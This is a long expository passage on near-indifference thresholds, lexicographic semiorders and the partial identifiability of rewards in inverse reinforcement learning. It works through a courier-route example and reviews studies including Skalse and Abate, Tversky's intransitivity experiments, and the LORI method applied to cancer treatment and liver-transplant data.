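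The courier may also value something that the task reward omits. If B runs beside a river and they would give up 0.5 for the view, then B is better than A for them, and treating the two as tied misrepresents their values. Robotics researchers differ on whether satisfying a preference can mean doing worse on the task. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects according to personal instructions, treats a preference as independent of the task goal. When the task is to put a mug on a table, the preference may be to turn the handle outward, and the robot looks for a trajectory that does both. *Assistax* (2025), a benchmark for assistive robots, instead adds a reward for the person's preferred force, speed and number of contacts, with a budget of 40% to 50% of the maximum reward per step. That budget is large enough that a robot may do worse on the task in order to be gentler.

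In defence of Tripathi and colleagues, their definition lets an observer score the job without listing everything the courier likes. An observer could also test it. If the courier has a threshold of 0.15 and the river only breaks ties, they will accept a loss of up to 0.15 for the river, and the same loss for a bakery or for both together. If they instead put a value on each attraction, the acceptable loss will vary and will usually be larger for both together than for either alone. One choice of B over A can't distinguish these explanations, but a series of choices with different gaps and attractions could.

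Intransitive indifference is a more serious problem because better data would not remove it. If the courier, like the robot described earlier, has a threshold of 0.15, no single reward function with exact ties can fit their choices among A, B and C.

The best repair is to let the subjective reward depend on which routes are open. Tripathi and colleagues require only that the chosen option tie with the best one, and the best one depends on what is available. For a set M of open routes, let m be the highest task reward in M, and define

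R̂(x; M) = m if R(x) ≥ m − δ, and R̂(x; M) = R(x) otherwise

With all four routes open, A and B are worth 10.0 and C is worth 9.8. With A closed, B and C are both worth 9.9. Maximising R̂ gives exactly the choices of the threshold rule. But R̂ is no longer a single reward function that an observer could learn on one set of routes and apply to another, and it contains no information beyond the original task reward and δ. For such a courier, it is simpler to keep the task reward and state the threshold.

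### Utility with a limited number of steps

All of this assumes that a person's own scale of value could be coarser than the task's. Economists have derived such scales from limits on how finely a person can tell rewards apart.

Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2022), in *Adaptive Cardinal Utility*, describe a person who chooses between two options whose true values lie between 0 and 1 and are assumed to be independent draws from the same distribution. The person does not observe the values directly, but has a utility function shaped like a staircase, with an equal step up at each of N thresholds. (These thresholds are positions on the scale of value, whereas δ is a difference between two values.) The person takes the option on the higher step and tosses a coin if both are on the same step, which is the only case in which they can choose the worse option.

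To make errors as rare as possible, the thresholds should divide the distribution into equally likely parts. Nine thresholds should split it into tenths. Two options then land on the same step 10% of the time, and the person chooses the worse one by coin flip in half of those cases, for an error rate of 5%. Thresholds are closer together where rewards are common, so the person distinguishes more finely among common rewards than among rare ones.

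The main contribution of Robson and colleagues is a simple rule for moving the thresholds towards the positions that minimise errors. Whenever a reward lands between two thresholds, both move a small distance towards each other, so intervals that receive many rewards shrink and the others widen. If the movements are small enough, the thresholds settle almost exactly at those positions, whatever the distribution of rewards. With larger movements, the thresholds adapt faster but less precisely. The person only has to register which interval each reward falls into.

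Minimising the number of errors ignores their size. Maximising the expected value of the chosen option requires less concentrated thresholds, because errors in a wide interval lose more value. Robson and colleagues show that a modified rule, in which thresholds are more likely to move across wide gaps, comes close to the best arrangement when N is large. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the remaining expected loss is only 1/(6(N + 1)²), or about 0.0017 with nine thresholds, even though the person chooses the worse option one time in twenty.

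This staircase is a subjective reward with exact ties, the kind Tripathi and colleagues need. It works like rounding, so its ties are transitive, but the edges of its steps adjust to experience. Robson and colleagues simulated nine thresholds in an environment whose values were evenly spread at first and then shifted towards the top of the scale. The thresholds soon moved close to the new deciles. Before the shift, an option worth 0.55 beat one worth 0.45, and options worth 0.92 and 0.95 tied. At the new deciles, the lowest threshold is about 0.63, so the first pair ties, and a threshold at about 0.93 separates the second pair.

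Average utility rose when the rewards improved, then returned to its original level as the thresholds caught up. Psychologists call this return to a usual level of satisfaction the hedonic treadmill. While rewards rise steadily, the thresholds lag behind and average utility stays higher. Someone with this kind of utility may therefore prefer a rising series of rewards to a falling one that is better overall.

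### Happiness with limited sensitivity

*Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2005) instead limits how finely an agent can compare expected happiness. The agent, a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit, chooses an action and receives an output that depends on the action and on chance. It knows how likely each output is under each action and compares actions by their expected happiness. Happiness has a fixed minimum and maximum, set here at 0 and 1. The agent cannot rank two actions whose expected happiness differs by δ or less, so it chooses at random among all the actions within δ of the best. Rayo and Becker ask which happiness function would lead such an agent to produce the most output, on the grounds that evolution would have favored that function.

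The answer depends on both limits. If the agent could detect every difference, any happiness function that increased with output would lead it to the best action. If happiness had no maximum or minimum, a steep enough function would make every difference noticeable. With both limits, the best function is a single step, with happiness 0 below some level of output and 1 at or above it. When δ is small, the step lies close to the expected output of the agent's best action, where choosing a slightly worse action lowers expected happiness the most.

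To see how much this helps, suppose the returns on the courier's routes vary around their expected values with a standard deviation of 1, and the courier cannot detect differences in expected happiness of 0.03 or less. One possible happiness function rises in a straight line from 0 at a return of 0 to 1 at a return of 20. Another jumps from 0 to 1 at a return of 10.

| Route | Expected return | Expected happiness, straight line | Expected happiness, step at 10 |
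|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| B | 9.9 | 0.495 | 0.460 |
| C | 9.8 | 0.490 | 0.421 |
| D | 7.0 | 0.350 | 0.001 |

The courier can rank all four routes with the step, but with the straight line A, B and C tie and only D is noticeably worse. If every return rose by 5 while the step stayed at 10, the courier would be happy after nearly every delivery. Expected happiness would be about 1.00 on route A and 0.98 on route D, so all four routes would tie. Moving the step to 15 would restore the ranking.

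Rayo and Becker derive habits and comparisons with other people from this need to move the step. If good and bad conditions tend to persist, an agent's last output helps predict the next one, so the step follows past success. If neighbours face the same conditions, their output is informative too, and the step follows theirs. The single sharp step results from assuming that extreme happiness carries no penalty for the organism. When Rayo and Becker add a penalty for departing from a moderate level, the best function can become a smooth S-shaped curve that is steepest around the same point.

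Both models make it plausible that a person's own scale has ties, but they are arguments about what evolution would favour. Neither tests whether people who choose slightly worse options do so because of such ties. Both models also count those choices as errors. Robson and colleagues write that limited discrimination is the only reason their agents make mistakes, and that behaviour approaches the standard theory as discrimination improves. A courier who takes B because both routes feel the same is indifferent on their own scale but still makes a mistake by the standard that shaped that scale. Rayo and Becker's agent knows the odds exactly and still cannot rank the actions, so complete knowledge of the environment, which Tripathi assumes, does not prevent such mistakes.

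A reward that predicts a person's choices may therefore be a poor measure of what is good for them. *Endogenous Risk Attitudes* (Steiner, Netzer and colleagues, 2021) finds a similar gap in a model of someone who perceives a gamble's rewards with some noise. If that person oversimplifies the risk, they will act as though they liked or disliked risk for its own sake, although with a correct understanding and enough information they would choose the higher expected reward. A robot that adopted the courier's R̂ as its goal would copy the courier's limited ability to tell options apart along with their tastes.

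If the scale adapts, R̂ can also go out of date while the task reward stays the same. A courier who arrives from a depot where returns ranged from 0 to 10 might have no threshold between 9.8 and 10.0, so A, B and C would tie. After some months on these four routes, the thresholds could move close enough together to separate A from B, and the courier might start taking A every time.

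## How tolerance for small differences makes an objective ambiguous

An observer who watches a courier for long enough learns which routes the courier takes, but may still not know how the courier values them. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from behaviour, and many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. If the observer also allows for the courier ignoring small differences in reward, even more reward functions fit, including some that reverse the apparent ranking of the routes.

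Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general definition of this ambiguity. Let f be the process that produces the evidence, so that f(R) is what the observer would see, given unlimited data, if the agent's reward function were R. Two reward functions belong to the same group when f(R₁) = f(R₂), and no further evidence of that kind can separate them. Now let g be whatever the observer wants to work out from the reward function, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless for this purpose if, for every pair of reward functions,

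f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Skalse and colleagues then describe g as tolerating the ambiguity of f. (This ambiguity tolerance is a property of how someone uses the learned reward. The tolerance ε is an amount of lost value.)

Suppose the observer knows that A is the courier's only best route. Values of 10.0, 9.9, 9.8 and 7.0 for routes A to D fit this evidence, and so do values of 10.0, 7.0, 9.8 and 9.9. A robot that has to take the courier's favourite route will take A in either case, so the ambiguity does no harm. But if the city closes A, the robot will take B under the first reward function and D under the second.

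### What optimal behaviour leaves open

Knowing every optimal action in every state is generally not enough to determine how policies rank by expected return. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that it is enough when there is only one state with two actions. With more states or more actions, there are always reward functions that agree on every optimal action but rank policies differently.

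The reason is visible in the condition for two reward functions to share their optimal actions. They do so exactly when there is a function ψ such that, for every state s and action a,

R₂(s, a) + γ E[ψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. Here ψ gives the value of each state under R₂. Every other action has to fall short of ψ(s), but the shortfall can be of any size.

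With one state and two actions, a policy is the probability of taking the better action, and a higher probability is always better. With a third action, comparing policies can also depend on how far each action falls short of the best one. If A, B and D are worth 10.0, 9.9 and 7.0, taking B every time is better than tossing a coin between A and D, which averages 8.5. If B is worth 7.5 instead, the coin toss is better, although A is the optimal action in both cases. Adding a second state can also make the size of these differences matter. An observer might know which of two routes is better in the morning and which is better in the evening, but not which mistake would lose more reward.

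There are exceptions. If two of three actions in a single state are optimal, the ranking of policies is fixed because it depends only on the probability of the third action. If every action is optimal in every state, all policies tie. Skalse and Abate consider these cases marginal.

This ambiguity is acceptable if the designer only wants an optimal policy. It is a more serious problem if the designer tolerates a shortfall of up to ε, because knowing which actions are optimal does not determine the size of the shortfall from other actions. Skalse and colleagues add that the whole ranking matters in practice because learning algorithms often fail to find an optimal policy.

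An agent that always breaks ties in the same way reveals even less. Skalse and Abate prove that if an agent's behaviour can leave out some of its optimal actions, the evidence may not determine which policies are optimal. For example, a courier who always takes A may value it above B, or may value the two equally and take A out of habit. An observer who wrongly concludes that the courier values them equally could build a robot that takes B.

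An agent that chooses noisily can reveal more about its rewards than one that always chooses the best action. Under the Boltzmann rule, the ratio of two actions' frequencies depends on the gap between their values, so enough observations reveal the size of the gap. Skalse and Abate show that any two reward functions with the same Boltzmann policy in an environment also rank all policies identically there. A threshold agent also departs from the best action, but its tie-breaking rule determines its choices among options within δ of the best, so those choices don't reveal the size of the gaps between them.

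Treating a threshold agent as a Boltzmann one would therefore be a mistake. Skalse and Abate show that, when an agent takes every action with some probability, an observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule will recover the right optimal policies if and only if the agent's most frequent actions in every state are exactly the optimal ones. A courier who tosses a coin between A and B fails this test, as does one who usually takes B for the shade. An observer who assumes exact optimality is worse off, because Skalse and Abate cannot offer the same guarantee if the agent follows any other model of behaviour.

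### One choice in the unit square

The effect of a tolerance is easiest to calculate for a single choice. An observer sees an agent choose b over a and knows only that both rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each possible pair of rewards is a point in the unit square, with R(a) on the horizontal axis and R(b) on the vertical.

If the agent is exactly optimal, R(b) must be at least R(a). The points that satisfy this lie on or above the diagonal, which is half of the square. With a tolerance ε, the condition weakens to

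R(b) ≥ R(a) − ε

With a tolerance of ε, the choice excludes only the points where a is better by more than ε. These points form a right-angled triangle in the lower right corner of the square, with two sides of length 1 − ε. The triangle's area is (1 − ε)²/2, so the choice admits 1 − (1 − ε)²/2 of the square. For a tolerance of 0.1, the triangle has an area of 0.9²/2 = 0.405, which leaves 59.5% of the square.

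| Tolerance ε | Share of the square admitted | Share admitted that ranks a above b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 59.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.3 | 75.5% | 25.5% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |

Both columns are percentages of the whole square. At a tolerance of 1, the choice rules out no pair of rewards, because no two rewards in the square differ by more than 1. Even at 0.1, about a sixth of the admitted pairs give the rejected option the higher reward. These shares are areas, and they are probabilities only for an observer who initially considered every point in the square equally likely.

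Adding options makes the difference larger. If the agent chooses b from n options, each with a reward between 0 and 1, the share of reward combinations that fit is

(1 − εⁿ)/n + ε

With no tolerance, an agent's choice from ten options is consistent with 10% of the possible reward combinations, and a choice from a hundred is consistent with 1%. With a tolerance ε of 0.1, the shares are about 20% and 11%. The share never falls below ε, however many options the agent turns down, because choosing b is always acceptable when R(b) is within ε of the highest possible reward.

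An exactly optimal agent would choose b on one day and a on another only if the two rewards were equal, so an observer who sees both choices is left with the diagonal, which has no area. With a tolerance of 0.1, both choices are consistent with any pair of rewards within 0.1 of each other. These pairs form a band around the diagonal that covers 19% of the square, and within it the observer has no evidence about which option is better.

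### Tolerance without a fixed scale

All of these figures depend on the rewards lying between 0 and 1. Without a fixed scale, a tolerance excludes nothing, because an observer can shrink any reward function with bounded returns until every option is within ε of the best, while keeping their ranking the same. With a tolerance of 0.15, an observer could claim that the courier prefers A to D by any ratio and still explain every trip along D by shrinking the rewards until the gap of 3.0 is below 0.15. A claim that the courier prefers D to A would fit the same trips equally well.

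Skalse and Abate meet the same difficulty when they measure how different two reward functions are. If R is a reward function and c is a tiny positive number, cR and −cR are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore standardise reward functions before comparing them, by removing differences that never affect how policies compare and then dividing by a measure of the size of what remains. The resulting distance gives an upper bound on the harm from using one reward function in place of another, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

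A tolerance can also be a share of the range, the gap between the best and worst options. The courier's routes run from 7.0 to 10.0, so a tolerance of 5% of the range is 0.15. But the range depends on which routes exist. If the city closes D, the range falls to 0.2 and the tolerance to 0.01, which is too small to admit B or C in place of A. If the city opens a route through a quarry that is worth −20, the range becomes 30 and the tolerance 1.5, which admits both. With only two options, any difference would be the whole range, so there could be no near-ties. The scale therefore has to come from a wider set of outcomes that stays fixed while the observer collects evidence.

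Making behaviour independent of scale also has a mathematical drawback. Skalse and Abate consider agents that give every action a nonzero probability and whose behaviour changes continuously with the reward. If multiplying the rewards by a positive number never changes such an agent's behaviour, then the agent behaves identically under every reward function. This is because any reward function can be shrunk towards zero without changing the behaviour, which by continuity must then match the behaviour under a reward of zero. An agent that tolerates differences of up to a fixed percentage of the range must therefore either change its behaviour abruptly somewhere or ignore its reward.

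### A reward that permits everything

Suppose the courier receives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever they do. Every policy then has a return of 1/(1 − γ), so every policy is optimal. Skalse and Abate call a reward function trivial if it gives all policies the same value. If the courier can break ties in any way, a trivial reward function fits every possible record of their deliveries, even with zero tolerance.

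A trivial reward function makes every action optimal, so knowing all the optimal actions would usually rule it out as an explanation of the agent's behaviour. But a record of behaviour shows only what the agent did, not which other actions it would have considered just as good.

This also limits what we can conclude from the claim that an agent is coherent, meaning that its choices maximise expected utility for some utility function. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes can swap one route for another and back again, paying a fee each time, and still be coherent. Coherence therefore rules out no behaviour without some restriction on indifference.

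Near-ties are too common for an observer to set aside as a special case. An observer could reasonably do this with exact ties when rewards can vary freely, because exact ties cover only the diagonal of the square of possible reward pairs, which has no area. With a threshold of 0.1, however, near-ties cover 19% of the square, and if ten independent pairs are drawn at random, the chance that at least one is a near-tie is about 88%. Many reward functions close to the trivial one also permit all behaviour. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.1, any reward function whose rewards at each step stay between 0 and 0.001 does so, because no two returns can differ by more than 0.1.

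### Limiting the use of indifference

An observer might look for the smallest threshold that fits the record, as Dziewulski does with purchases. Without further assumptions, that threshold is always zero, because a constant reward fits every record. Dziewulski avoids this by assuming that shoppers always notice a large enough improvement, which rules out a constant utility.

Even with a restriction of this kind, several reward functions may fit at the smallest threshold. Suppose that an agent chooses b over a, then c over b, and then a over c. Exact maximisation would require all three rewards to be equal. If the observer requires the best and worst rewards to differ by 1, the smallest threshold that fits is 0.5. One solution gives a, b and c rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5. Choosing b over a then loses no reward, and each of the other choices loses 0.5. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and 1 fit equally well,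 as do rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, so the observer can't tell which option is best.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of evidence reduces ambiguity whenever each distinguishes between some reward functions that the other does not. They suggest that data from several environments could meet this condition, since most sources of evidence about a single environment seem to leave similar ambiguities.

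What an observer can learn about a threshold agent's rewards depends on how the agent breaks ties. Suppose the agent treats rewards within 0.1 of each other as tied, and the observer offers it payments of known value as an alternative to option a. The agent switches from a to the payment when the payment reaches 0.6. R(a) is 0.5 if the agent breaks ties in favour of a, and 0.7 if it breaks them in favour of the payment. An observer who doesn't know which rule the agent uses can't tell which value is correct, however many payments they offer. If the agent instead breaks ties by tossing a coin, its choices will be mixed for payments between 0.5 and 0.7, and the observer can infer from the midpoint that R(a) is 0.6.

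Ambiguities that were harmless in one situation can also matter in a new one. Suppose that rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself, and that route B is dry half the time and flooded half the time. A reward function that gives 1 for either outcome has the same expected value as one that gives 12 for a dry road and −10 for a flooded one. If the chance of flooding rises to 60%, the first still averages 1 but the second averages −1.2. Skalse and Abate show that evidence from one environment generally can't guarantee a good reward function for another, even when the environments differ very slightly. Observing the courier's choices under both flood risks would help to distinguish the two reward functions, if the difference were large enough for the courier to act on.

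A third possibility is to limit how often the observer may explain a choice by indifference, for instance to 5% of choices. Any such limit is partly arbitrary, because it depends on what counts as a choice. A courier who picks one of four routes each day makes one choice a day if only routes count, but hundreds if every lane change counts. The courier is probably indifferent about most lane changes, so under a strict limit the observer would have to invent preferences about lanes.

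A better approach is to specify how the agent breaks ties, at least in terms of probabilities. If a threshold agent tosses a coin between tied options, the chance of it choosing b over a twenty times in a row is about one in a million. If b is better by more than the threshold, the agent is certain to make those same choices. Indifference is therefore still possible, but it explains the record poorly. In the square, with a threshold of 0.1, twenty choices of b would leave mainly the 40.5% of points where b is better by more than 0.1. This is less than the half that remains under exact optimality, because a consistent choice is now evidence of a difference larger than the threshold.

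The reward an observer infers from an agent's behaviour depends on how they assume the agent breaks ties. A courier who is indifferent between routes but always takes the first one on the map would look like one with strong preferences. An observer could test for this by reordering the map. If the courier still takes the same route in every test, explaining the choice by a constant reward and a rule of always taking that route only moves the preference into the tie-breaking rule.

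### Rival accounts of the same agent

Some ambiguity would remain even if the observer could predict every choice. Aronowitz argues in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* that almost every theory of approximately rational behaviour has a rival that makes the same predictions but divides the agent into different parts.

Aronowitz's main example is a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. The diner switches to the Xi'an noodles when the menu turns out to include Lanzhou noodles too, which they like less than the Xi'an noodles. In a model by Andrew Howes and colleagues, the diner has stable preferences but can consult them only through noisy samples, so the comparison with Lanzhou noodles is a hint that the Xi'an noodles are good. Aronowitz calls this the structural account. Her dispositional account uses the same mathematics but identifies the diner's preferences with their disposition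 to produce those samples, an idea she adapts from Thomas Icard.

The two accounts have identical inputs and outputs, yet they assess the diner differently. On the structural account, the diner's preferences are consistent but their choices don't always reflect them, while on the dispositional account, the choices always reflect the preferences, which depend on the menu. Aronowitz doubts that decision theory can settle which account is right, because its ideal agents are defined by what they choose and have no inner workings. Brain data might make one account look needlessly complicated, but there is no agreed test of which neural state counts as a preference. Simplicity favours the structural account for very consistent agents and the dispositional one for very erratic agents, and people seem to fall in between.

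Aronowitz doesn't claim that the argument is conclusive, and her detailed case concerns models based on sampling, but the argument carries over fairly naturally to thresholds. The courier may prefer A to B but be unable to detect the difference reliably, or their preference may just be the coarse comparison, in which A and B tie. These accounts could agree about every choice the courier will ever make, including choices made with better maps or more time. An observer who only wants to predict deliveries can use either account. But a dispatcher who moves the courier from B to A gives them something they prefer on the first account and does nothing for them on the second.

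### When a standard utility is close

Some small departures from the standard theory are less of a problem. The main results of *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (Chambers and Echenique, 2025) concern agents who nearly satisfy one of the usual conditions on preference. Such an agent has a utility function u that represents its actual preferences and is close to a function ℓ of the standard form.

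Their first theorem concerns lotteries over a finite set of prizes. The agent's preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, the best and worst lotteries must be sure prizes, and a higher chance of the best prize rather than the worst must always be better. Each lottery is then exactly as good as some mixture of the best and worst prizes, and u is the probability of the best prize in that mixture. If two lotteries have utilities u₀ and u₁, an expected-utility maximiser values a lottery that gives the first with probability λ and the second otherwise at

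λu₀ + (1 − λ)u₁

Chambers and Echenique allow the agent's actual value to differ from this by less than some amount η. They prove that some expected-utility function ℓ agrees with u on every sure prize and differs from u by less than (k − 1)η on a lottery with k possible prizes. To prove this, they build the lottery up one prize at a time, and each step after the first adds an error of less than η. With η = 0.02 and four prizes, u and ℓ differ by less than 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

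A second theorem relaxes the independence condition and gives a weaker bound. Chambers and Echenique illustrate a violation of independence with a version of the Allais paradox. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed in, so independence requires the preference to stay the same. Using a standard model of such choices, they calculate that raising the 25% to 27% is enough to restore the preference for the $3,000 option. If an error of 0.02 in the mixing probabilities is enough for all lotteries over n prizes, the theorem guarantees an expected-utility function within 0.02n² of u. With three prizes this bound is 0.18, but with eight it is 1.28, which guarantees nothing because both functions lie between 0 and 1.

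When the bound is small, it gives a tolerance a clear meaning. Suppose the agent's actual utility u and the standard utility ℓ never differ by more than κ. Then the option that maximises ℓ is worse under u than the best option by at most 2κ, because ℓ may overrate the first by κ and underrate the second by κ. Chambers and Echenique stress that such distances are meaningful only if the two functions share a fixed scale, which is why both run from 0 to 1.

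They obtain a similar result for discounting. If an agent's preferences over delayed payments depart from a constant discount rate by a factor of at most 1.05, some constant rate matches its discounting to within about 5% at every date. However, Skalse and Abate show that an observer who gets the discount factor slightly wrong can infer a reward function that is very wrong. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, adding 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward never changes how policies compare, whatever number Φ assigns to each state, because the additions cancel out over time. With a discount factor of 0.98, they leave a remainder of 0.01Φ(s′). If Φ is 1,000 in some state, this is an extra reward of 10 for each visit. The evidence does not rule out such extremes, although a learning algorithm that favours small rewards would avoid them.

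The theorems of Chambers and Echenique also don't apply directly to a threshold agent, whose indifference is not transitive. Such an agent has a utility function, the u of Luce's model, but its comparisons don't determine the size of gaps above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, the courier makes the same comparisons between routes whether D is worth 7.0 or 9.5. A choice between C for certain and a coin toss between A and D could distinguish the two cases. If D is worth 7.0, the coin toss averages 8.5 and the courier takes C, which is worth 9.8. If D is worth 9.5, the coin toss averages 9.75, close enough to C that the courier is indifferent. This test works only if the courier values a coin toss at roughly the average of its outcomes.

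## Secondary criteria that decide between near-equal options

A courier who treats routes A and B as equally good still has to take one of them. Suppose the courier also cares about noise, but only when the difference between two routes' returns is small enough to ignore. This ordering of objectives is lexicographic, like the ordering of words in a dictionary, which goes by the first letter and then, where the first letters match, by the second.

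| Route | Expected return | Homes disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 40 |
| B | 9.9 | 25 |
| C | 9.8 | 10 |
| D | 7.0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.15, A and B tie on return. B disturbs 15 fewer homes, so the courier takes B. D disturbs nobody, but the courier still prefers A to D because A's return is 3.0 higher, which is more than the threshold. Without the threshold, noise would never affect the choice between these routes, since no two returns are exactly equal.

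In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) calls this rule a lexicographic semiorder, because it applies Luce's threshold to the first objective in a lexicographic ordering. His example is an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. If two candidates score within 3 points of each other, the employer treats them as equally intelligent and hires the more experienced one.

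### Cycles of strict preference

The rule has a serious defect, which appears as soon as the courier compares A, B and C in pairs:

- B beats A, because the returns differ by only 0.1 and B is quieter.
- C beats B, for the same reason.
- A beats C, because the returns differ by 0.2, which is more than the threshold.

The courier therefore strictly prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. Under a semiorder alone, A ties with B and B ties with C, and strict preference is still transitive. The second objective breaks those two ties in the opposite direction to the preference for A over C. In Tversky's own example, three job applicants score 2, 3 and 4 for intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 for experience. With a threshold of 1, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

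Tversky looked for such cycles in people's choices between gambles. The five gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, in steps of 1/24 and 25 cents. Their expected value rose with probability, from $1.46 to $1.83. The card for each gamble gave the payoff as a number but showed the probability only as a black sector on a disc, which made small differences in probability easy to ignore. Tversky predicted that people would choose between neighbouring gambles by payoff and between distant ones by probability or expected value.

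Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a preliminary session, and the eight who showed signs of this pattern then compared every pair of gambles twenty times. The first of them chose the gamble with the higher payoff in 75% to 85% of comparisons between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. Six of the eight had a cycle in their majority choices, and a statistical test rejected transitivity at the 5% level for five. One participant described almost exactly the predicted rule, but when asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he said he didn't think so.

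Tversky selected these participants because they showed the pattern, so the experiment is weak evidence of how common it is. Later researchers have also questioned whether his results show intransitivity. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, point out that Tversky's analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true preference order. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsider his data and argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences is lacking. Birnbaum (2010) ran three new tests and found that few people's choices between gambles fit any lexicographic semiorder. The rule necessarily produces the cycle, but people may not follow the rule often, at least when they choose between gambles.

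Ariel Rubinstein proposed a related procedure in 1988 that gives neither objective priority. Buschena (1994), in *The Effects of Similarity on Choice and Decision Effort*, describes it for gambles that pay a single prize with some probability. Two prizes, or two probabilities, are similar if they differ by less than a threshold. If only the prizes are similar, the person chooses the gamble with the higher probability. If only the probabilities are similar, they choose the one with the larger prize. Rubinstein leaves the choice open when both or neither are similar, while Buschena assumes that people maximise expected utility when neither is similar.

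This gives a simple explanation of the Allais-type choices described earlier. Probabilities of 25% and 20% are similar, so people take the $4,000 prize over the $3,000 one. But 100% and 80% are not similar, so people weigh both options fully and may well take the certain $3,000. In a variant by Aizpurua and colleagues, the threshold for treating probabilities as similar shrinks as the prizes grow, since the same difference in probability matters more when more money is at stake.

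Rubinstein's procedure can also produce a cycle. With Tversky's gambles, a probability threshold of 0.05 and a payoff threshold of 10 cents, neighbouring gambles have similar probabilities, so a person chooses the larger payoff each time. The two extreme gambles are dissimilar in both probability and payoff, and a person who falls back on expected value will choose the $4.00 gamble, which completes the cycle.

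### Inferring ordered rewards from preferences

*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) proposes a method called LORI for inferring the objectives, their order and the thresholds when a person is thought to rank objectives in this way. It uses counts of how often someone preferred one option to another. The counts may conflict, because one person can be inconsistent and a group can disagree.

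The model has an ordered list of reward functions r₁, r₂ and so on. At each stage i, the person finds x better, finds y better or declares a tie, with probabilities given by the noisy threshold formula for comparisons that can end in a tie. A tie passes the decision to the next reward function:

P(x over y) = P₁(x over y) + P₁(tie) × P₂(x over y) + P₁(tie) × P₂(tie) × P₃(x over y) + …

Each stage has its own α and its own threshold, which Hüyük and colleagues write as εᵢ and which corresponds to δ here. With a smaller threshold, fewer decisions reach the next objective. A higher αᵢ makes the choices at that stage more consistent.

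Suppose the courier has α = 10 and a threshold of 0.15 for return, and the quieter route always wins on noise. Between A and B, B wins on return 8% of the time and the returns tie 55% of the time, so the courier chooses B about 62% of the time. By the same calculation, the courier chooses C over B and A over C about 62% of the time each, so the majority choices still form a cycle.

Hüyük and colleagues regard this as an advantage of their model, because no single reward function with a threshold can produce such a pattern. Their example has three options with reward pairs (−0.6, 2), (0, 0) and (0.6, −2), and sets every α and threshold to 1. However, the formula alone gives each of the first two preferences in the cycle a probability of only 0.48, because the options tie on both objectives in about 10% of those comparisons. The probabilities rise to 0.53 if a coin toss settles these ties.

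To fit the model, the observer chooses a general form for the reward functions, such as weighted sums of measurable features. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights and thresholds to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Each α can be fixed at 1, since this only sets the units of each reward. The observer doesn't have to specify the order of the objectives, because the search covers every order. Earlier methods for learning lexicographic preferences needed a list of the relevant attributes and learned only their order.

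A long list of objectives is hard to recover because later objectives rarely affect decisions. The tenth, for example, matters only when the options tie on the first nine. In a simulation with ten true reward functions, Hüyük and colleagues found that fitting a model with more than seven did not improve its predictions.

### Cancer treatment and liver transplants

Hüyük and colleagues tested LORI on simulated cancer patients, who were either treated or not at each of 20 steps. Treatment shrinks the tumour but lowers the white blood cell count. The first objective was to keep the average cell count high, with no credit for exceeding 5, and the second was to keep the tumour small. The simulated clinicians followed the best policy half the time and acted at random otherwise. A simulated expert then compared 1,000 pairs of the resulting treatment histories.

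The baselines were Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers one reward function from the clinicians' behaviour, and T-REX, which infers one from the expert's preferences. Behavioural cloning, which copies the clinicians without inferring a reward, was a third baseline for the treatment policies.

| Method | Accuracy on new preferences | How often its policy beats the clinicians' |
|---|---|---|
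| Behavioural cloning | – | 55.7% |
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | 88.1% | 65.6% |
| T-REX | 89.1% | 65.7% |
| LORI | 92.4% | 71.5% |
| True optimal policy | – | 75.1% |

LORI did best, but its accuracy varied by 2.7 percentage points over five runs, not much less than its 3.3-point lead over T-REX. The test also favoured LORI, because Hüyük and colleagues generated the expert's preferences from LORI's own model. When they used a single weighted reward instead, LORI was about as accurate as T-REX (96.9% against 97.0%), so its extra reward function did little harm when it wasn't needed.

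The second experiment used real data on liver transplants in the United States in 2019, covering 4,070 patients and 3,942 organs. Each time a patient received an organ, Hüyük and colleagues counted it as a preference for that patient over the others waiting, which gave about 2.45 million comparisons. They described each patient by need (how few days the patient was expected to live without a transplant) and benefit (how many days the organ would add).

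T-REX learned a constant rate of exchange, with one day of need worth about 1.6 days of benefit. LORI learned two rewards, the first depending almost entirely on need and the second almost entirely on benefit. The threshold on the first reward was 0.8944, or about 64 days of need at a weight of 0.0139 per day. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that no difference in benefit can outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days.

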